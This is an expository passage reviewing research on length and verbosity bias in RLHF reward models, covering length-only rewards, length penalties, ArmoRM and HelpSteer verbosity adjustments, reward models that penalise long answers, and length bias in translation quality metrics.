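An answer y earns the full reward of 1 when it has the target length L, and less the further it is from the target in either direction. They set L at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared each trained policy with the model it had started from:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
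|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length-only reward, no penalty for drift | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, a formula that doesn't use an answer's content did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

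Any bias towards length in the annotators, which were LLM judges, can't fully explain this result, as the bottom row shows. On WebGPT, the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 141 tokens and did slightly worse than the typical answer, while the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length had therefore changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty for drifting from the starting model was responsible. Repetitive padding is improbable under that model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Consistent with this, removing the penalty made the WebGPT and RLCD answers longer and less successful.

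The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models than against long answers. As far as the annotators could tell, these reward models gave almost no benefit beyond that of an instruction to write at a certain length. They were also weak by later standards, so a length formula may not match a current reward model.

### The length penalty and two benchmarks that disagreed

Dong and colleagues had noticed length bias in early experiments, and this was one reason they ranked answers with a reward model instead of a model that compares two answers at a time. A reward is a number, so one can subtract something from it. Their penalty was

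$$\tilde{r}(x, a) = r(x, a) - 0.001 \times \text{characters in } a$$

where x is the prompt and a the answer. An extra 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, costs one reward point. Of two answers with equal rewards, one that is 1,000 characters longer now has only a 27% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula.

This is a heavy penalty for a reward model whose correlation with length is only 0.06. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, or about 400 characters, the penalty removes 0.4 points for each standard deviation of extra length. For the penalty to cancel the bias exactly, the rewards for a single prompt would need a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, which is large given that a 3-point lead already means a 95% chance of winning. Unless the bias grew a good deal in later rounds, the penalty probably overcorrected and created a preference for short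 answers.

Dong and colleagues trained one policy with the penalty, one without it, and a third with UltraRM-13B as the reward model. They tested all three on AlpacaEval 2, using the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They also used Arena-Hard, which has 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena. A GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's, in this case without adjusting for length.

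| Reward used in training | Average response length | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 745 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Their own reward model | 656 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Their own, with the penalty | 382 | 38.1 | 22.1 |

The paper gives no unit for response length, but it is probably tokens, since 656 characters would be only about 110 words, which is short for such difficult prompts. If so, the penalty shortened the average answer by about 1,100 characters. The order of the three lengths fits the causal account, because the reward model with the stronger correlation led to the longest answers and the penalized reward led to the shortest.

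The concise policy, trained with the penalty, lost to the UltraRM-trained policy on Arena-Hard but did better on AlpacaEval 2 and on five of six academic tests. Dong and colleagues therefore suspect that Arena-Hard favours verbose answers and needs a length-controlled version of its own.

Their explanation may be right, but the same numbers would appear if the concise policy had left out material that hard questions require, or if AlpacaEval's length control gives short answers too much credit. Length can't be the only thing that counts on Arena-Hard, because the policy with the longest answers scored almost 5 points below the one whose answer length was 656. Adding the penalty moved each academic test score by less than 2 points, some up and some down, so the model had not lost much knowledge or skill. But these tests mostly check for a correct answer and reveal little about whether an explanation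 is complete. The paper doesn't report a human comparison of the concise and longer answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, which would be the most direct evidence. It also tests only one penalty strength.

An earlier attempt by Singhal and colleagues, which added a length penalty to the reward in PPO, was less successful. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD, the answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens and won only 44% of comparisons with those of the unpenalized policy. The later attempt likely did better because its reward model had learned more besides length, so the policy could still improve in other ways when longer answers no longer raised the reward.

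### Rewritten answers and newer reward models

These correlations don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested the effect of length with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o answered 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, rewrote each answer to make it longer while changing nothing else, then shortened the long version. The researchers compared the long version with the re-shortened one so that both would have any side effects of rewriting.

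Four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset, scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time on average, while human raters preferred it only 33.7% of the time. This is stronger evidence of verbosity bias than a raw correlation with length, because the models usually favored the longer version in the same pairs where people usually favored the shorter one.

Three raters judged each pair, and the human figure comes from the 89 pairs left after Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and split votes. The reported agreement score implies that the raters agreed unanimously on only 14 of these, fewer than expected if they had voted at random. The majority verdict on any single pair is therefore unreliable, but the total of 59 to 30 in favour of the shorter versions is unlikely to be due to chance.

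The rewriting also affected content and readability. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a convoluted one that adds jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. The raters may therefore have been rejecting the prose as much as the length. This could also explain why they preferred shorter answers when raters in other studies, who mostly saw answers that a model had written to be thorough rather than lengthened afterward, preferred longer ones.

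Bharadwaj and colleagues ran similar tests for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged across these four features and length, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being preferred was slightly negative for human labels (−0.12) and clearly positive for a reward model's (+0.36). These averages don't give the correlation for length alone.

Their analysis of the training data complicates the causal account. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, an imbalance a reward model could exaggerate. For length, however, they report that the correlation with human labels was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer version. If so, the reward models acquired a preference for length from data in which longer answers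 had no obvious advantage. They may have learned it indirectly, through lists and other features that make answers longer, or inherited it from the language models they were built on. The study doesn't test either possibility.

Reward models released since then still tend to score longer answers higher. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used Skywork-Reward-V2, then at the top of a leading reward-model benchmark, to rank five answers to each of 5,000 expert-level prompts. The correlation between reward and length was 0.31. Fein and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 for two other reward models on the answers in the RewardBench 2 test set. These figures are not comparable with the 0.19 and 0.06 from 2024. The *PiKa* figure, at least, pools answers to different prompts, and none of them controls for answer quality.

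The relationship may also depend on answer length. According to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond about 100 tokens, perhaps because each further sentence adds less information. The answers in *PiKa* averaged around 1,300 tokens, well past that point, so differences between prompts could explain some of the 0.31.

Yin and colleagues also give two figures that don't have this problem. The reward model picked the longest of the five answers for 30.8% of prompts, when chance would give 20%, and its chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters against 4,969 for the rejected ones. They reasonably conclude that length was not the dominant factor. But they used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as preference pairs for DPO, much as Dong's team had done, so a policy trained on those pairs learns from chosen answers that are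 on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

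## Scoring verbosity separately from helpfulness: Wang et al. (2024)

The length penalty that Dong and colleagues used subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character, whatever the question. A reward model can instead score verbosity separately from helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. Developers can then see how much verbosity contributes to the overall score and adjust its weight.

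Scoring verbosity separately requires ratings of verbosity. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provided such ratings to counter verbosity bias in models trained on ordinary preference data. People rated the dataset's 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhilin Wang of NVIDIA led that work. Haoxiang Wang of the University of Illinois led two papers in 2024 that used the ratings to control verbosity. The first introduced directional preference alignment, and the second introduced a reward model called ArmoRM.

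### A direction between helpfulness and verbosity

A reward model with a single score learns something like the average preference of its raters. If most of them like full answers, the users who want short ones get full answers too. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, let each user set the balance:

$$R = v_1 \times \text{helpfulness} + v_2 \times \text{verbosity}, \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$$

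Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the pair (v₁, v₂) is the user's direction. Suppose one answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, while a shorter one scores 62 and 45. In the direction (1, 0), which counts only helpfulness, the longer answer scores higher, 70 to 62. In the direction (0.8, −0.6), the shorter one scores higher, 22.6 to 20. A user with this second direction would give up to 0.75 points of helpfulness to avoid one point of verbosity.

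The researchers trained a reward model to produce the scores, starting from Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and using data from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The reward model's helpfulness score is the average of four of GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and its verbosity score comes from HelpSteer's human raters.

The policy was another copy of Mistral-7B, which received the direction as part of its prompt. For each question, the researchers drew five directions at random, had the policy write 16 answers for each, and kept the answer with the highest R. They then fine-tuned on the answers they had kept. They did this for four rounds, each costing about 60 GPU-hours, and switched between two halves of the UltraFeedback prompts so that the policy always wrote answers to questions it hadn't just trained on. (In the first round, a model trained to hit requested scores wrote the answers,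 because the starting model had never seen a direction.)

All the directions lay between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), so none of them rewarded verbosity. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward it, because helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together and a policy trained only for helpfulness will write more anyway. The direction (1, 0) therefore still tends to favor longer answers, even though it gives verbosity no weight. If the helpfulness score overrates long answers, a user who asks for pure helpfulness gets all of that bias and can't tell which direction would cancel it.

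An earlier method, SteerLM, had users request particular scores, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. There may be no summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that meets both targets, and the model's response to an impossible request is hard to predict. Specifying a direction instead of exact scores avoids this problem because some achievable answer always has the highest R.

The researchers compared their policy with Zephyr-β, which others had trained with DPO from the same starting checkpoint and on the same UltraFeedback data. On 2,000 held-out prompts, with ten directions for each, the new policy's answers scored higher for helpfulness at a given level of verbosity. However, the scores came from the same reward model that had picked the training answers. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the policy beat a SteerLM model but was only "competitive" with Zephyr-β. The researchers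 suggest that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences differ from those of their reward model.

AlpacaEval was also a poor test of this method. The paper reports the ordinary win rate, which tends to be higher for detailed answers, so a policy that obeys a request for brevity would be expected to score lower. The more relevant test would have people set a direction and then say whether the answers suited them, but the researchers did not run it.

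RLHFlow, the open-source project that released the trained policy, gives one sample of its output. The prompt sets the objective as 97 times helpfulness minus 26 times verbosity, a direction 15 degrees from pure helpfulness. Asked for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, the model wrote about 210 words. Only about half of them tell the story, and the rest cover the play's date, source, themes and film adaptations. A user who wanted only the plot would need a larger angle, to penalise verbosity more, and even that might not be enough.

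### How ArmoRM produces a score

A developer ranking answers for training usually has no individual user to ask how to weight qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, so ArmoRM sets the weights itself. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) illustrates why visible weights are useful with a hypothetical reward model that bases 60% of a response's score on length and 40% on helpfulness. If developers could see those shares, they could change them to 0% and 100%.

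The researchers started with 19 kinds of rating, or objectives, from eight datasets. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and a dataset of programming answers supplied five each, and the remaining four include a safety label. Ratings carry information that preference pairs lose, since answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same preference as answers rated 2 and 3. The researchers rescaled every rating to a scale of 0 to 1. They kept similar objectives separate, such as HelpSteer's and UltraFeedback's versions of helpfulness, because different raters had followed different instructions.

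Next, they took the Llama-3 8B reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained, froze its network and added a layer that predicts all 19 ratings at once. Training minimises the squared error

$$\lVert w^{\top} f(x, y) - r \rVert^2$$

where f(x, y) is the list of numbers into which the frozen network condenses prompt x and answer y, r the list of actual ratings, and w the weights of the new layer. No response has all 19 ratings, so the calculation skips the missing ones. With the network frozen, this is ordinary linear regression, and the researchers could run it on a CPU. But it also limits ArmoRM to features that the older reward model had already learned.

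The last component is a gating network, which combines the 19 predicted ratings into one score. It assigns each objective a weight based only on the prompt, so every answer to the same prompt gets the same weights. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Safety, for instance, should get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when the user wants help with a maths problem. Wang et al. trained the gate on preference pairs from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

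### Subtracting verbosity from the other scores

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives were "highly correlated with verbosity". A gate with non-negative weights cannot remove this. If it gives objective i the weight g_i, the covariance of the combined score with verbosity v is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i g_i r_i,\; v\Big) = \sum_i g_i\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, v)$$

Covariance has the same sign as correlation, so when every term on the right is positive, the total is positive too. To make it as small as possible, the gate would have to put all its weight on the least affected objective. Verbosity is one of the 19 objectives, but the gate can't subtract it from the score because the weights can't be negative.

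The researchers therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from each objective before the gate combines them:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i v$$

They choose each multiplier λ_i so that the adjusted score has a correlation of zero with verbosity across UltraFeedback. They use Spearman's rank correlation, but the calculation is easier to follow with Pearson's, the standard correlation coefficient, for which

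$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

Suppose four answers have verbosity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and helpfulness scores of 2, 4, 3 and 5. The covariance is 1 and the variance of verbosity is 1.25, so the multiplier is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

| Answer | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Amount subtracted | Adjusted helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
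| Third | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The fourth answer had the highest helpfulness score, 1 point above the second. But it is also 2 points more verbose, which costs it 1.6 points, so the second answer overtakes it. The adjusted scores have no correlation with verbosity. (Spearman's coefficient is zero here as well, and would be for any multiplier between 0.5 and 1, because it depends only on the order of the answers. With many thousands of answers, the range of suitable multipliers becomes very narrow.)

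The second answer may not be the better one, because the multiplier would be 0.8 whether the scorer had overrated long answers or the long answers really were more helpful. Wang et al. take the correlation as a sign of strong verbosity bias, but if some of it reflects quality, the subtraction removes that too. They don't list the correlations, so it is hard to judge how much quality the subtraction might remove. In HelpSteer's human ratings, helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.26. The stronger correlations may come from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback or from the features of the frozen network.

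The verbosity score has weaknesses. Only one person rated each HelpSteer response. The responses also averaged about 500 characters, while the preferred answers in UltraFeedback average 280 tokens, or roughly 1,100 characters, so ArmoRM has to rate the verbosity of answers about twice as long as the ones it learned from.

A zero correlation with verbosity for each objective doesn't guarantee a neutral final score either. The correlation is zero across a whole dataset, but may still be positive or negative for a particular prompt. Rank correlations also don't add up the way covariances do, so scores that each have a Spearman correlation of zero can have a nonzero correlation when combined. And the gate trains on pairs from UltraFeedback and the Reddit dataset SHP, in which preferred answers are longer on average. This can push the gate to give more weight to whichever adjusted scores still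 rise with length on a given kind of prompt.

The weights can at least be inspected, though they aren't always easy to understand. In a post announcing the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues show the largest ones for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". Verbosity has a weight of −0.109, which is meant to offset the verbosity contained in the other scores and doesn't show that ArmoRM prefers short answers to this prompt. The largest weight, +0.199, goes to a rating of the complexity of computer code. It is unclear why that should matter most for a question about synonyms.

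### What the RewardBench scores show

RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. ArmoRM got 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. A HelpSteer2 reward model with 340 billion parameters got slightly more, 89.3.

| RewardBench category | Underlying reward model | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
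| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from Chat Hard and Reasoning. Chat Hard pairs a very good answer with a good one, while Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one. If the bad answers were often short, a reward model that had stopped relying on length might well improve on Chat Hard and get slightly worse on Chat. But ArmoRM also has 19 objectives and a gate, unlike the older model, and was trained on new data. That data includes 80,000 pairs based on step-by-step maths solutions, which might explain the gain in Reasoning.

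The paper doesn't report retraining the gate with every multiplier set to zero, which would have shown what the verbosity adjustment contributed. The researchers also didn't check whether the adjusted scores now favour short answers, which could happen if the subtraction removed some real quality. They could have started by measuring ArmoRM's accuracy gap. They didn't train a policy with ArmoRM either, so they have no evidence about how long such a policy's answers would be.

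### HelpSteer2 and the difference between short and simple

*HelpSteer2* (Zhilin Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combines the scores in a simpler way. At least three people rated each of about 21,000 responses on the same five attributes as before. The reward model predicts all five ratings, and fixed weights combine them into one score for every kind of prompt.

The instructions to raters distinguish complexity from verbosity. Complexity is the level of language, from words a child would understand (0) to those of an expert (4). Verbosity is wordiness relative to what the user asked for, so a two-sentence reply can be verbose if the question called for a yes or no. This is an advantage over counting characters. But raters were told to mark a long answer as verbose whether its length came from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so a penalty on this score penalizes useful content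 as well as padding.

In these ratings, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer. Zhilin Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the raters less. However, the new responses came from stronger models and were three times as long on average, so the correlation may also have fallen because extra words added less.

For RewardBench, they searched for the weights that gave the best results:

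| Attribute | Weight in the 70-billion-parameter model | Weight in the 340-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

(The paper prints the 0.30 as "0, 3", which must be a misprint, since it would otherwise list one weight too many.)

Both models penalise verbosity but reward complexity, so they can still score technical language above plain language. Suppose the nine-word explanation of statins from earlier, which is full of biochemistry, scores 4 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, and the longer one in plain English scores 1 and 2. If they're equal on everything else, the smaller model puts the technical version ahead by 3 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.40 = 2.05 points. To catch up, the plain version would have to score about 1.4 points higher on both helpfulness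 and correctness.

As with ArmoRM, a negative weight on verbosity doesn't make the total score favour short answers. Helpful and correct answers are slightly wordier on average, and complex ones probably are too, so the other attributes pull the total up as verbosity rises. One can estimate the balance for the smaller model from the published spreads and correlations of the human ratings, leaving out coherence and assuming that correctness is related to verbosity and complexity in the same way as helpfulness is. If ρ is the correlation between complexity and verbosity, which the paper doesn't give, then

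$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{total}, \text{verbosity}) \approx 0.08 + 0.29\rho - 0.23$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{total}, \text{complexity}) \approx 0.50 - 0.21\rho$$

The first is zero when ρ is about 0.5, so the total might be close to neutral on verbosity. The second is positive for any possible value of ρ, so the case that these weights favour complex language is stronger than the case that they favour brevity. The weights also reflect what works on RewardBench, which isn't necessarily what users want.

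Zhilin Wang's team dropped complexity and verbosity from the 70-billion-parameter reward model's score when they used it to train policies, and kept the other three weights. This left no penalty for long answers in the reward, but the policies' answers hardly changed in length. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the answers averaged 1,514 characters before this training, 1,497 after PPO, and 1,492 after two stages of DPO, the second of which used the reward model.

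Wang et al. argue that learning to predict verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish it from quality. The stable lengths fit that idea, but a simpler explanation would be that the human ratings contained little preference for verbosity. Training the same reward model without the verbosity ratings would help show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

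## Reward models that favour short answers

Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) report that the developers of several leading reward models curated their training data so that long answers would have no unfair advantage. Some of the resulting models penalise length instead, at least on maths problems. This finding is the main evidence that reward models can have a simplicity bias.

### Correct answers, short and long

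Three of the five reward models tested belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applies the same training pipeline to different underlying language models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

The maths problems are the ones described earlier, from a collection called GSM8K. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times to supply a correct and an incorrect solution. It then rewrote the correct one "in a much more verbose way", which raised its average length from 171 to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

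| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model has a verbosity bias. When the solutions are of similar length, its accuracy is no better than chance, so it can't tell correct maths from incorrect. It still has the highest accuracy of the five models when the correct solution is verbose, because it can then choose correctly just by picking the longer solution.

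The other four models have the opposite bias. They usually score a concise correct solution above the wrong one, but less often when the correct solution is rewritten to be longer. For AllenAI's model, the net drop is 25 percentage points, so in at least a quarter of the problems it scored the correct solution above the wrong one before the rewrite and below it afterwards.

Fein and colleagues suggest that the attempt to remove verbosity bias overcorrected. This could easily happen, because a reward model will learn to penalise length if curation leaves shorter answers winning more often than their quality warrants. But the DeBERTa model is also older than the others and built on a different language model, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

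Comparisons among the newer models are more informative. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points and Skywork-Llama-8B lost 7.5, although they started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their training must have made a difference, though not necessarily the part meant to counter verbosity. The three Skywork models shared a training pipeline but lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points, so the underlying language model matters too. Training the same model on the data before and after curation would test the explanation directly.

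### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. One can treat h, the list of numbers into which a reward model condenses a prompt and answer, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise ones. The line from the second average to the first gives a direction for length, p, which they scaled to have a length of 1. They then removed from each answer's point whatever lay along that direction:

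$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

When the head's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, w · h, the reward after the repair is

$$r' = w \cdot h - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

The term p · h measures how far an answer lies in the verbose direction, and w · p is the change in reward points per unit of that distance. If w · p is −0.5 and a verbose solution lies 4 units further along than a concise one, the verbose solution loses 2 points relative to the concise one, and the repair restores them. In a model with verbosity bias, w · p is positive, so the repair takes points away from long answers. Unlike a length penalty, the procedure can correct a bias towards either short or long answers, and nobody has to choose the size of the correction.

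| Reward model | Concise, after repair | Verbose, after repair | Remaining difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −5.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −6.4 |

AllenAI's model improved the most on verbose solutions, from 56.2% to 75.5%. The two Qwen-based models also recovered most of what they had lost. Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model lost its bias but was left unable to judge the maths.

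One direction may not capture everything a model encodes about length. In a separate check, Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using the reward model's internal numbers, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing a single direction lowered the score from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI's model, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for the smallest Skywork model, which seems to encode length in several directions.

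The repair only slightly lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The average fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the largest losses for DeBERTa (2.2 points) and AllenAI (1.9 points).

### What else the rewriting changed

The Llama model that lengthened the solutions may have introduced mistakes, and the paper doesn't report any check that the verbose versions were still correct. A lower score for a solution with a new mistake would be justified, so it wouldn't show a bias against length.

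Mistakes introduced by the rewriting are unlikely to explain the whole result, because all five reward models scored the same rewritten solutions. Suppose a solution with such a mistake still beats the wrong answer half the time. Then 30% of the rewritten solutions would need to contain mistakes to explain Skywork-Llama-8B's loss of 7.5 points. That is a high error rate for the rewriting model, which only had to expand solutions it was given. The same 30% would explain only about 9 of the 25 points that AllenAI's model lost.

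The repair, which removes the direction from concise to verbose, provides more evidence that mistakes were not common in the verbose solutions. If they had been, that direction would partly have represented mistakes, and removing it should have made it harder to tell correct concise solutions from incorrect ones. But for the four newer models, accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point.

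It is harder to rule out that the reward models were penalising awkward prose rather than length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, warn that imperfect rewrites can badly distort estimates of what a reward model responds to. They address this by rewriting each answer twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Fein and colleagues compared rewritten solutions with originals, so any penalty for awkward prose in the small Llama model's lengthened solutions would be counted as a penalty for length. The repair can't separate the two either, because its direction includes everything that the rewriting changed consistently.

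A fourth set of solutions, verbose and wrong, would have helped identify the cause of the errors. If length itself lowers the score, a reward model should be about as accurate when comparing two verbose solutions as when comparing two concise ones. If the rewriting obscures the reasoning that makes a solution correct, accuracy should stay low. The reward model has made an error in either case, but length may not be the cause.

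### Ordinary answers and other subjects

Developers usually apply reward models to ordinary answers from a policy. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 807 other GSM8K questions. They also compared 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions, which cover many subjects. They calculated the correlation between reward and length for each prompt, and the table gives the averages.

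| Reward model | Correlation on GSM8K | Correlation on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.065 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.134 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | −0.061 |

On ordinary maths answers, the newer models' rewards are almost unrelated to length. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the lengths of 64 attempts at a school maths problem probably differ by much less than the gap between 171 and 477 words. The penalty may apply only to unusually long answers. It also seems to have little effect when a reward model chooses among ordinary answers. With best-of-64 selection, the repair raised the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

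On AlpacaEval, the Skywork models' rewards rise slightly with length. Yin and colleagues also found that their Skywork reward model chose slightly longer answers to expert-level prompts. The Skywork models' length penalty may therefore be specific to maths, or to solutions lengthened by rewriting. AllenAI's model had the largest penalty in maths and is the only one whose rewards correlate negatively with length on AlpacaEval, so it may have a mild general preference for brevity.

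That preference may be partly justified. Fein and colleagues built new length directions from AlpacaEval answers and removed them from the reward models. They then used the original and repaired models to pick the best of 64 answers and compared the picks by length-controlled win rate. Picks from four of the repaired models won between 51% and 54% of the time, but picks from AllenAI's repaired model won only 46%. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares authors with this study, also reports that the repair helped four of the five models.

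Applying the direction from maths to other subjects could also increase a bias towards long answers. On RewardBench 2, the repair cut the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For the four newer models, the correlations were already between 0.27 and 0.47, and the repair raised them slightly. Fein and colleagues interpret this as the repair undoing an overcorrection. That interpretation is right only if these models also undervalue long answers outside maths, and the AlpacaEval results give little reason to think that the Skywork models do.

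Even in maths, not all reward models favour short answers. Those that grade each step of a solution can favour longer steps. *CoLD* (2025) attributes this partly to redundant phrasing and wordy transitions, and adds a length penalty to counter it.

### Shorter or plainer?

The verbose maths solutions may have been easier to follow than the concise ones, since the rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and for every step in detail. Lower scores for the verbose solutions are therefore not evidence that a reward model prefers plain language. Testing for that preference requires changing the language while keeping the length about the same.

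The jargon test by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes closest. GPT-4o rewrote answers using technical terms, then rewrote the results in everyday language at roughly the same length. For example, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in one version and "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in the other. Human raters preferred the jargon version in 19 of the 91 pairs with a clear majority (20.9%). Four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset preferred it 47.5% of the time.

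These reward models had no clear preference, although people strongly preferred plain language. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The two percentages imply that they would have disagreed on about 49% if their choices had been unrelated to people's. Whatever made people choose the plain version seems to have had almost no effect on the reward.

These models favour plain language less than people do, the opposite of a simplicity bias. Their training data may be partly responsible. In training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, that answer was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 750 extra pairs in which the rejected answer was full of jargon, along with 250 ordinary examples. Afterwards, the models preferred jargon-filled answers about 26 percentage points less often, which is roughly the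 human level.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found similar evidence in Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues tested. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, they searched for features that raise its reward but make an answer worse in the judgment of another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. One language model proposed candidate features, and others added each feature to existing answers while trying to keep the length about the same. The 17 candidates that reached the final test included technical vocabulary from cognitive psychology in answers about whether the chatbot is conscious, and long, multi-sentence bullet points in lists of ideas for TikTok videos. Only 10 of the 17 held up in that test, so each is weak evidence by itself, but a reward model that generally favoured short, plain text would be unlikely to produce candidates like these. The HelpSteer2 weights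 don't suggest a preference for plain language either, because they reward complexity.

Long sentences and complicated grammar make text hard to read, as jargon does, so a more complete test would vary all three. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo rewrote passages to be easier or harder to read at roughly the same length, and human readers found the easier versions easier. Researchers could compare a reward model's scores for such pairs, but no published study seems to have done so. The current evidence of simplicity bias in reward models is about length, not plain language.

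### Translation metrics that expect errors

A penalty for length also appears in machine translation, where its cause is better understood. Quality estimation metrics score a translation without comparing it to one written by a person. Developers use them to filter training data and choose among candidate translations. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them. MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi are models trained on human assessments of translations, and the other two are prompts for Google's Gemini. Such metrics are largely based on adding up errors. On a 100-point scale, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20.

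The researchers took documents that professionals had translated from English into ten languages and carefully revised. They scored the first segment of each document, which was one or two sentences long, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. If the translations contain no errors, the score should stay the same, but all four metrics gave lower scores as the text grew. From one segment to five, scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX, depending on the language, and by 1.8 to 8.5 for Gemini when the prompt asked it directly for a judgment.

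Some of this may be legitimate, since even a careful translation can have small flaws and a longer one has room for more. A 4-point drop would require one real minor error in the four added segments, which is possible, but an 8-point drop would require one in every second segment, which is hard to believe of revised professional work.

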